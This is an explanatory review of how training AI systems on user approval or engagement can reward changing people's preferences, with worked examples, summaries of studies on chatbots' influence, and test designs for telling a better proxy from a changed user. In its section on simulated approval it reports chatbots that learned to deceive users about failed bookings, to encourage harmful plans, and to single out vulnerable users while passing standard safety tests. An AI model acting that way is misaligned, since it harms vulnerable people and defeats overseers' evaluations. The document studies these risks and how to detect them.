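Doing nothing scores +100 in every row because it leaves Bob in his original state, so his final preferences are the same as his initial ones.

Suppose a developer tests a proxy that always ranks showing the content above doing nothing. Its agreement score is 90% if Bob gives his view at each step, 0% if he answers all ten questions before the system starts, and 100% if he answers them all at the end. The proxy and the system's behavior are the same in all three tests. A rival proxy that always ranks doing nothing higher would score 100% with the original Bob and 0% with the conspiracy theorist. A developer who recruits only people who already use the system would reject this rival proxy.

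Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, but in which the original preferences seem less obviously right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the later Diana, though others would think the trainer should leave her alone. Since the two examples have the same mathematical structure, no formula based only on the rewards could favor both the original Bob and the later Diana, so the developer needs a reason from outside the scores to choose between earlier and later preferences.

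### Adding up points from different selves

The +800 also depends on treating 100 points from the conspiracy theorist as canceling 100 points from the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison is disputed even between two times in one person's life. People's choices between responses cannot establish a common scale, because adding the same number to all of one Bob's scores does not change his predicted choices but could change which policy earns the higher total.

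Another of their examples shows how misleading such a total can be. In her original state, a person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. In her influenced state, she gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. She prefers inaction in both states, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. But her scores are higher in the influenced state, so a system that adds up her reward at each moment does best by keeping her there. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points. Influencing her for nine steps and then doing nothing on the last earns 185, with 0 for the first step, 20 for each of the next eight and 25 for the last.

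Whether a test exposes the problem depends on how the person is asked for her preferences. If she rates each step, her average rating rises from 5 to 18.5, and the influencing system looks far better. If she compares the two actions at each step, she prefers inaction every time and agrees with the system only on the last step, for a score of 10%. Comparisons would not protect Bob this way, because he does prefer the content once he has changed.

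The way developers collect data can determine which of Bob's three verdicts a system follows, sometimes without the developers deliberately choosing one. Carroll and colleagues roughly match common training methods to these totals, under several simplifying assumptions. A recommender that learns from clicks over time scores each step by the user's preferences at that moment. In standard RLHF, a labeler judges a response after reading it, so her label reflects any shift in her view that the response caused. This resembles scoring by final preferences. A developer who fits a reward model to a user once and then optimizes for it over long conversations scores everything by the user's initial preferences.

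Developers usually collect held-out labels the same way they collect training labels, and at the same point in the interaction. If the training labels come from people who have just read a persuasive response, the test labels do too.

### Long horizons and short ones

Influence often costs something at first, so whether it pays depends on the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. With Bob, and rewards scored at each moment, the totals over short horizons are:

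| Steps counted | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | +30 |

A system that counts only one or two steps gets its highest score by leaving Bob alone, but one that counts three or more gets its highest score by changing him, even if Bob is the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that score each step by the person's preferences at that moment. If the horizon is long enough, every best policy changes the person, provided that certain conditions hold. The number of possible situations must be finite, and every action must have a single certain outcome. The person must have just two cognitive states. She starts in one and moves to the other, permanently, only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach. After the change, the system must be able to earn more reward per step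 in the long run than it ever could by leaving her as she was.

This is because changing the person lowers the score only once, while the gain continues. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. Even a tiny gain per step is therefore enough, and the person's original objections do not matter as long as they lower the score by a finite amount. Bob's example falls outside the theorem because he returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing. If he could never return, the theorem would apply, since his long-run reward per step would be 100 with influence and 10 without. The theorem's conditions are enough to create an incentive, but Bob's example shows that incentives can also arise without them.

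A short horizon rules out plans that take many steps and makes slow efforts to change someone less worthwhile. But it can also hide the later harm from influence that raises the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline wins a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later.

Suppose a trusting reader gives clickbait 3 points and ordinary news 2. After one piece of clickbait, she permanently loses her trust and gives ordinary news only 1 point and clickbait none. A system that maximizes only the next score shows her clickbait. Over ten steps, clickbait followed by nine news stories earns 12 points, while ten news stories earn 20. The best ten-step plan shows nine news stories and then clickbait, for 21 points, because her loss of trust comes too late to lower any score the system counts.

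According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon that removes clickbait might also reward the system for building a compulsive habit in the user, which takes more time. No single horizon removes every kind of influence, and we don't yet know how often real recommenders learn the slower kinds.

A developer may not be able to tell how far ahead a system plans from how it makes its choices. Suppose a video site always picks the next video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. It appears to plan only one step ahead, but its predictions come from sessions in which its own later choices affected how long people watched. If the developer keeps retraining it on new sessions, its choices can approach those of a system that plans for the entire session. Carroll and colleagues show that this repeated retraining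 is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning procedure if the predictions are accurate enough, though they add that real sites change too much for the match to be exact.

### Incentive, intent and effect

In their terms, an objective creates an *incentive* for influence in a given setting if every policy that is optimal for the objective influences the person. The incentive comes from the objective and from how the person responds, and it can exist before anyone has trained a system. Training may never find an optimal policy, so a system trained on such an objective might never influence the person. A badly trained system might also influence the person when an optimal policy would not.

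Carroll and colleagues include influence that is only a side effect, so an incentive in their sense does not imply intent either. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions happen to change people's preferences. The best policy then influences people, although changing them adds nothing to its score. An earlier, narrower definition requires that control over the person's preferences would itself let the system achieve a different score. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because accidental influence may still be harmful.

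A validation test can at most detect an effect on people, and a single agreement score cannot do even that. Bob, the conspiracy theorist, agrees with the system at step ten, just as he would if he had always liked conspiracy content. Asking him about his preferences at the start and again at the end would reveal the change. To show that the system caused it, the developer would also need to know how his preferences would have developed without the system.

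A test that finds no influence on Bob does not rule out an incentive to change him. A system that plans two steps ahead leaves him alone and would pass a careful test, but if an engineer later extended its horizon to three steps, its best policy would be to change him. To discover this beforehand, the developer would need an accurate model of how Bob responds to the content, and could then calculate or simulate the best policy at each horizon.

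Agreement scores also can't reveal intent, because Bob gives the same answers whether the system changed him for the sake of reward or as a by-product of something else. Some evidence could come from an experiment on the system rather than a comparison with Bob's preferences. Researchers could remove the reward for the content he likes as a conspiracy theorist, retrain the system and check whether it still shows him that content. If it stopped, the reward was probably driving the behavior.

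## What is the evidence that AI systems change what people prefer?

An incentive to change people is not evidence that any system has changed them. To look for such changes, researchers let people talk with chatbots and then ask what they prefer. The answers often shift, but a shift can have several explanations. Suppose a woman who usually buys sturdy walking boots discusses two pairs with a chatbot and then picks the lighter pair:

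- Her *preference* may have changed. She now cares more about weight than sturdiness, and would choose lighter boots next year too.
- A *belief* may have changed. She still wants sturdy boots, but the chatbot told her that the heavy pair lets in water.
- Only her *reported answer* may have changed. The conversation kept returning to weight, so weight was on her mind when she chose. By next week she would pick the sturdy pair again.

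A proxy that favors light boots gets a higher agreement score whether the change is only in a person's reported answer, in their beliefs or in their preferences. Time and new information should help distinguish these cases. A shift in the reported answer alone will fade, a changed belief should change again when the person gets better information, and a changed preference should persist despite both. Most experiments end too soon to check this, so classifying their results takes some judgment.

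Many of the experiments report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower one 56% of the time when *d* = 0.2 and 64% of the time when *d* = 0.5. With no effect, it would be 50%.

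### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from users simulated by other language models. Earlier work had found incentives to influence users in simulated recommender systems, but this experiment used conversation.

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. It talked with simulated users about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. Each user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved kinds of response more likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated chatbot. In every setting, some harmful response could win approval. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was endorsing harmful plans, leaving out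 risks, agreeing with extreme opinions and reporting failed bookings as successful.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then gave most of the simulated users better judgment, so that they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users would still reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details of their background. It gave those users harmful encouragement and behaved well with everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

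An ordinary validation test would probably miss such behavior. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and they would approve of what the chatbot told them, slightly raising the agreement score. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same on these tests as the original.

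Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to help users with personal problems, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

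This is good evidence that training on approval can change how a chatbot behaves, but weak evidence that chatbots can change people. The chatbot could win most of the simulated users' approval without changing them. Some already wanted encouragement or held the political opinion, and the users with failed bookings had a false belief about what had happened. The chatbot's advice altered what users did, and so how they rated it later, only in the setting about risky decisions. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, where the incentive to change people could be stronger, but the training became unstable and harmful behavior did not clearly increase.

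In a study by Wen and others from the same year, training on feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That is a change in belief, but later experiments, most from 2026, have measured changes in real people's values, opinions and choices. In those experiments, however, the researchers steered the chatbots with instructions and did not train them on the participants' approval.

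### Answers that shift and shift back

A chatbot can affect people's stated priorities without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas taken from real online posts. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when his partner liked where they lived. After each one, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values.

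The groups' tasks differed only on the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and never to tell them what to recommend.

Rahman and colleagues subtracted the importance people gave to social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from the importance they gave to personal ones, such as success and independence. Compared with people who only read, those who talked with a chatbot moved toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale. The effect size was between 0.37 and 0.51, depending on the chatbot. The three chatbots shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, mainly by raising the importance they gave to success and status.

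Most of this had disappeared by the next task, the third dilemma, when nobody used AI. The groups then differed by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. That task took only about six minutes. Only on this dilemma did people who had talked with a chatbot vary less in how sharply they ranked their values, although they did not converge on the same ranking.

A shift that fades within minutes looks like a change in the reported answer. The conversation probably made some considerations easier to bring to mind, as a question can when people construct a preference while answering. Extra time may also have contributed, since people with a chatbot spent almost four minutes longer on the dilemma.

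The conversations affected the advice people wrote as well as the answers they selected, at least shortly afterwards. The advice shared more words and meaning with the messages their chatbot had sent them than with messages the same chatbot had sent someone else about the same dilemma.

Even a brief shift in preferences can distort a validation test if people give their labels right after reading a response. The same person might give a different label if asked again after another task.

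### Beliefs about policies and about chatbots

Much larger shifts occur when researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a topic unrelated to politics.

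AI persuaders moved people's ratings about 13 points further than the non-political chat did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the policies and earned bonuses for success.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of information in the AI's messages, which averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When they limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that people changed their views partly because they heard more facts and arguments, which would make it a change in belief. Those beliefs were not necessarily true, and a long message might also impress people who do not weigh each claim.

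The effect on a proxy's agreement score could be large. Among people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. A proxy that always predicts support would score 0% on these opponents before they talked with the AI and 48% afterward, although the proxy hadn't changed.

In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. People gave away money rather than just moving a slider, so the result is hard to explain as only a change in the answers they reported. But we can't tell from a donation made right after a conversation whether the person has come to care more about charity, has learned something about Save the Children, or would give again next month.

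People also learn about chatbots by using them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Two such experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6, gave usable results from 944 people.

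Before the conversation, 67.7% of the people who went on to talk with an AI had chosen an AI over a human stranger, and afterward 70.1% said they would choose one next time. Among those who talked with a human, the share choosing an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. The gap between the groups afterward therefore came mostly from the drop among people who talked with a human, which suggests that five minutes with an AI did little to make people want more of it.

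Most of the gap therefore came from people moving away from AI after talking with a human. The comparison over time is rough, since the wording of the choice changed slightly and the groups differed a little at the start. The experiments also had no group that talked to nobody, so they cannot show how either group's choices differ from those of people who had no conversation.

Changed beliefs could explain both movements. People who talked with an AI rated its emotional support more than a point higher than they had expected to (*d* = 0.91), and people who talked with a human found humans much less judgmental than they had feared (*d* = 1.02). Someone who wants support without judgment could keep that preference throughout and still change her mind about where to find it.

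### Preferences after days or weeks of use

A single conversation leaves little time for a preference to develop. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, also studied 981 people who talked with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

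| Assigned topic | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. There was no group without AI for comparison, but people assigned to non-personal topics used the same chatbot every day and their choices barely changed. Familiarity alone was therefore not enough, and the change seems to have come from discussing personal things with the chatbot.

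This is closer to a changed preference than anything in the five-minute experiments, because it built up over a month and the question did not describe the human as a stranger. It may still be a change in belief, since people who spent the month discussing personal matters with a chatbot had a chance to learn whether it was good at that, unlike those who discussed history and technology.

Another weakness is that fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The rest dropped out, missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. Perhaps as a result, the groups already differed by more than 11 points at the start. However, chance differences usually shrink on a second measurement, and this difference grew to 24 points.

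*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported other results from the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Fang, Liu and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Neither the assigned topic nor the chatbot's form (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) made much difference to these outcomes. Some differences were statistically significant with daily use held constant, but the largest coefficient was 0.11, for emotional dependence, which was measured on a five-point scale.

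Even those small differences are hard to interpret. People talked longer with the voice versions, so comparing people who talked for the same amount of time means comparing people who may differ in other ways. People who used the chatbot more also ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk and may have talked more because they were lonely. A month of chatbot use appears to have changed whom people said they would confide in, but to have had little effect on how lonely they were.

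A chatbot's manner may matter more than its voice. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. They define *sycophancy* as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. All three chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. Over three weeks, people in the AI groups had 12 conversations about dilemmas in which agreement could be harmful, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

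People usually preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points weaker among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70, *d* = 0.20).

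The gap could have narrowed without anyone's preferences changing, because people rated the chatbot they had been using, so the two groups rated different products. If everyone likes to feel understood, people will give higher ratings to a chatbot that makes them feel that way. The group without AI had no assigned chatbot to rate, so comparing the other groups with it could not show whether preferences had changed.

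The drop in social satisfaction is better evidence of influence, since both groups were judging their own friends and families. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to users comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by those people. But this was an exploratory measure, and the two groups did not differ significantly on several related ones: how much time they spent with others, how well other people understood them, and how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong.

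A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests that expectations may shift before relationships do. Compared with people who had used the neutral chatbot, people who had one conversation with the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18). The experiment did not check whether they actually needed more effort.

Replies tailored to the individual might have larger effects than agreeable ones. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third started with no information about the user.

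Personalization did not significantly affect how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, or how much they said they had disclosed. It also did not make them more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice. People in both personalized groups were slightly less likely than the others to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, the opposite of what one would expect if knowing more about users were enough to give a system influence.

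People's attitudes changed more with repeated use than with personalization. Over the course of the study, people in all three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. By the end, they were also more accepting of other people sharing intimate information with chatbots or seeking friendship from them. Every group used AI, so these changes may partly reflect other causes, such as people getting used to the study or answering the same questions repeatedly.

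People became less comfortable asking humans for advice, except those whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. At the end, that group was more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalization was (*d* = 0.29). A similar difference for friends could have been due to chance. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the difference for experts probably comes from the chatbot's design. Akbulut and colleagues guess that a chatbot drawing on a bank of personal data seems more like a machine and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person.

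### How long the changes last and whose score they favor

| What changed | Most likely kind of change | Comparison | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value priorities | Reported answer | Reading an AI-written text | One task later, when most of it had gone |
| Policy views | Belief | A non-political chat | Right after the conversation |
| Choice of AI or a stranger | Belief | A conversation with a human | Right after the conversation |
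| Choice of AI for personal issues | Belief or preference | Other topics with the same chatbot | After 28 days of use |
| Satisfaction with social life | Belief or preference | A neutral chatbot | During three weeks of use |
| Comfort asking experts for advice | Belief or preference | A chatbot without personalization | After five days of use |

People's answers clearly shift after they use AI, and in the donation experiment their behavior shifted too. The evidence that their underlying preferences change is much weaker. In the studies lasting days or weeks, the final measurements came while people were still using the chatbot or had just finished, so a permanent effect would look the same as one that lasts only with regular use.

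The effects of a conversation can outlast it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments. Those judgments were still affected two weeks later, while neutral chats had no such effect. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, which had detectable effects after four weeks. Some shifts may therefore last longer than the one in value priorities, particularly when someone has designed the conversation to produce them.

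Whether a change in people's preferences raises a system's score depends on what the score measures. If it measures use, it will rise when people become more willing to take personal problems to an AI. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated choices can reflect earlier exposure, an existing preference or both.

A score that counts people's choices between chatbots would favor sycophancy. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A proxy that rewarded agreement would match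 that majority, and so would favor the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week study. The choice shows that many people already like agreement after three exchanges, but not that they come to like it more with use.

A more direct check is whether the people who change the most also rate the system higher. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's shift in values with seven ratings of the chatbot, including its quality and trustworthiness. The ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be chance with 150 people. The study found no clear sign that chatbots were rated higher when they shifted people's values more, but it was too small to rule out a modest link.

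The cause of the changes is even less certain. In the simulated experiment, training on approval changed a chatbot's behavior, but the experiment involved no real people. In the experiments with real people, some kinds of chatbot behavior changed people's answers, but that behavior came from commercial models and the researchers' instructions. The two results are plausibly connected, since sycophancy appears in both, but no experiment described here tested whether training a chatbot on people's approval changes what those people prefer.

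Ordinary chatbots may already be somewhat inclined to approve of what users say. Language models tend to agree with users by default, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to add a second step that removed approving language from their neutral chatbot's answers. Training on human approval may be partly responsible for this tendency, but Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was still unclear how much came from such training and how much was already present in the text that models first learn from.

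To find out whether a chatbot changes what people prefer, researchers would have to train it on real people's feedback over repeated rounds and measure whether their preferences moved toward what it produced. Williams and colleagues did not attempt this because repeatedly deploying the chatbot and collecting new ratings would have been very expensive. In the settings they studied, it could also have exposed real people to the harmful encouragement their simulated users received.

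## Which comparisons can tell a better proxy from a changed person?

Suppose a podcast app uses a proxy to predict which of two episodes a listener would rather hear. Before launch, the proxy agrees with 71% of people's choices. Six months later, a new proxy agrees with 82% of users' choices. The new proxy may be better, or six months of recommendations may have changed what listeners like. The company can't tell from these two scores alone how much of the 11-point rise came from each, so it needs other comparisons.

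### Recording preferences before people start

The simplest design is to record people's preferences before they use the system and ask again later. Suppose the new proxy agrees with 74% of the choices people made before launch and 82% of the choices the same people make now. The proxy is the same in both tests, so the 8-point difference must come from a change in people's choices. The app may not have caused that change, though. In six months, a new show can become popular, or listeners can change jobs and no longer have a long commute.

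How researchers ask the second time also matters. For the PRISM dataset, people described in 2023 how they wanted an AI model to behave. About 22 months later, *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of them their old descriptions and asked whether these still represented their preferences, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed. This result may overstate how stable their preferences were, because people will often accept even an answer they rejected when told it was theirs, as Wu's choice blindness experiment showed. A better follow-up would have people write a new description before seeing their old one. The descriptions were also broad, and someone who still wants concise answers may have changed her mind about which of two answers is better.

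The question also has to stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues began their three-week experiment by asking how people felt about taking personal problems to AI chatbots in general, but later asked about the particular chatbot each person was using. They therefore left the first answers out of their main analysis, though including them led to the same conclusion. A developer who subtracted the first answer from the last would have mistaken the effect of changing the question for a change in preference.

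### Making a random group wait

The company can separate the app's effect from everything else that happens in six months by randomly choosing half of the people who sign up to start at once and having the other half wait. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, and outside influences such as a popular new show should reach both. If their preferences differ after six months by more than chance would explain, the app has influenced people. The waiting group provides the no-system baseline only for the group as a whole, so the company still won't know what any particular user would have liked without the app.

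The two designs work best together. In the 28-day experiment by Shi and colleagues, the final gap between the personal and non-personal groups was 24.2 points, but 11.4 points of that gap were already present on the first day. The growth of 12.8 points is a much better estimate of the effect of the personal conversations.

Even this estimate covers only the effect of the topic, because both groups used the same chatbot. The comparison group determines which influence a test can detect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. By the end, people with the warmer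 versions scored 5.8 points higher than people with the colder ones on a 100-point scale of wanting AI companionship in the future, after allowing for their answers at the start. This is the effect of a warm chatbot compared with a cold one, and people with no chatbot might differ from both.

Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 other people talk to a version once and return a month later. In this group, the warmer versions made no detectable difference to how much people wanted companionship. The contrast with the month-long study suggests that repeated use matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so they treat differences between them as associations rather than effects.

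### Testing both proxies on both groups

The strongest design tests the old and new proxies on both groups, a method called *cross-evaluation*. The company stops adjusting either proxy before anyone in the experiment starts using the app, which runs on the new proxy. Six months later, it collects 1,000 choices from users and 1,000 from people still waiting. The choices are between pairs of episodes that neither proxy was fitted to.

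| | People still waiting | People who used the app |
|---|---|---|
| Old proxy | 71% | 79% |
| New proxy | 74% | 82% |

Reading across a row, the proxy stays the same and the people differ, so changed people account for 8 points. Reading down a column, the people stay the same and the proxy differs, so the better proxy accounts for 3. If *A* stands for the agreement score, the whole rise is

$$\begin{aligned} A(\text{new, users}) - A(\text{old, waiting}) &= \underbrace{A(\text{new, waiting}) - A(\text{old, waiting})}_{\text{better proxy: } 3} \\ &\quad + \underbrace{A(\text{new, users}) - A(\text{new, waiting})}_{\text{changed people: } 8} \end{aligned}$$

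A company that credited all 11 points to its new proxy would overstate the improvement almost fourfold.

Researchers who study *performative prediction*, meaning predictions that affect what they predict, use a similar split. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and others, defines a measure of how badly one model does on a population that another model has shaped. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe two ways for a model to do well. *Learning* means fitting people as they currently are, and *steering* means moving them to where the model fits better.

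Regular retraining can't replace the comparison with people who are still waiting. If the company refits its proxy to users' latest choices every month until the proxy stops changing, that stability doesn't show that the company has found out what listeners want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber, because the data collected under such a model give no reason to change it, even if a different model would do better. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that the original theory leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one.

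### When the two effects interact

In the table above, the new proxy is 3 points better with either group. The effects *interact* if its advantage depends on which people the company tests. Here is a different set of results with the same headline rise from 71% to 82%:

| | People still waiting | People who used the app |
|---|---|---|
| Old proxy | 71% | 71% |
| New proxy | 68% | 82% |

The new proxy is now 3 points worse than the old one for people who have never used the app, and 11 points better for people who have. The company has replaced its proxy with a worse one, and the entire rise comes from changes in the listeners. Testing users with the old proxy alone would not show that they had changed, because their choices moved away from it as often as toward it.

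This pattern can also arise if the company fits the new proxy to choices from people who have already used the app for months. The new proxy may then match users best because it reflects tastes that an earlier version of the app gave them. The company therefore has to finish fitting both proxies before the experiment begins.

A rise across both rows can also happen without anyone's taste changing. Suppose people in the waiting group give their usual answer 80% of the time, and six months of choosing episodes makes users steadier, so they give theirs 91% of the time. If the old proxy picks the usual answer on 85% of pairs and the new one on 90%, they will score 71% and 74% with the waiting group and 79% and 83% with users. These scores nearly match the first table, although nobody's usual answer has changed. Asking some of the questions twice in each group would show whether users had become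 steadier.

Chance also affects these scores. The *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's score and the true one, is about 1.4 points for 1,000 choices at about 70% agreement, and about 2 points for a difference between two such groups. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain an 8-point difference between groups. The 3-point difference between proxies can be measured more precisely than a difference between groups, because both proxies are scored on the same choices and a difficult pair tends to lower both scores. Interactions are harder to measure because they are differences between differences. All of these errors are larger if a few people supply most of the choices.

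### A few people who change completely

Suppose 2% of users go from 40% agreement with the proxy to 100%, and nobody else changes. The average rises by 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to target a group of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by comparing users with a waiting group, the company would need about 23,000 choices from each group. Even then, it couldn't tell from the averages whether a few people had changed completely or everyone had changed a little.

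Following individuals works better. If 1,000 listeners each make 20 choices before using the app and 20 afterward, the 20 affected people will go from matching the proxy on about 8 choices to matching it on all 20. Someone who agrees with the proxy 70% of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it on all 20. A cluster of large jumps among users but not in the waiting group would be hard to explain by chance. The company could then look for what the affected people have in common and check its answer on new users.

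Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a sign of wanting more. Over time, 23.0% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. By itself, this figure is weak evidence of a vulnerable group, because about a quarter of people would show the pattern if each measure rose or fell by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with the warmer versions.

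### Simulating the people who never used the system

A waiting group can reveal influence only after the system has had time to influence people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate this influence before launch from records of the lists earlier recommenders had shown and the items people had picked.

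They trained a neural network to estimate a person's current preferences from her history. A fixed formula turned the estimate into a prediction of what she would pick from the next list, and training adjusted the network so that these predictions gave her actual picks a higher probability. To simulate how her preferences would change under a recommender she had never used, they let it choose the next list, used the network to simulate her pick, added both to the history and repeated these steps.

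They also simulated a recommender that chose items at random, to approximate having no recommender. They call the preference changes that occurred with it *natural preference shifts*. They could then score any recommender's items by the person's preferences at that moment, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with the random recommender. For some recommenders, they added the second and third scores to the training objective. This penalized items that people liked only because the recommender had changed their preferences.

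The tests used simulated people, whose true preferences were known. These people tended to adopt preferences that were easier for the recommender to satisfy, and some preferences produced more engagement than others. The table gives average total scores for three of the recommenders.

| Recommender | By preferences at the moment | By initial preferences | By preferences under the random recommender |
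|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next score | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes the long-term score | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes the long-term score, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Judged by people's current preferences, the long-term recommender without the penalty was the best of the three, but it was the worst by either of the other measures. It had pushed most people toward one narrow set of preferences. Adding the penalty lowered the score on current preferences by about 30%, but the recommended items then also suited the preferences people would otherwise have had.

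Those scores rely on the simulated people's true preferences, which a real company wouldn't know. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the penalized long-term recommender still scored higher overall than the unpenalized one, but the unpenalized one looked much less harmful than it was. Judged by the preferences people would have had under the random recommender, the unpenalized one had an estimated score of 2.05 and a true score of −1.09. A company relying on the estimate would have concluded that people would have liked the items even without the recommender's influence.

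The researchers deliberately set up the simulation so that changing people's preferences would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real preferences are probably more complicated. The method also needs a reasonably accurate formula for how people choose. A random recommender influences people too, since a listener who gets random episodes will mostly hear the kinds that are most common in the catalog.

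### Giving the system bad information on purpose

A proposal from an online discussion of AI alignment needs no unexposed group. It treats people's approval as a distorted view of what they actually want, and tests whether a system can cope with distortions chosen by the tester. For example, a person enters her preferences in a hurry, the system acts on them, and she judges the result after she has had time to think. She could also enter them while drunk and judge the result sober, or a friend could try to work them out from her gestures. Programmers could also distort the data directly, which would let them try many more kinds of error.

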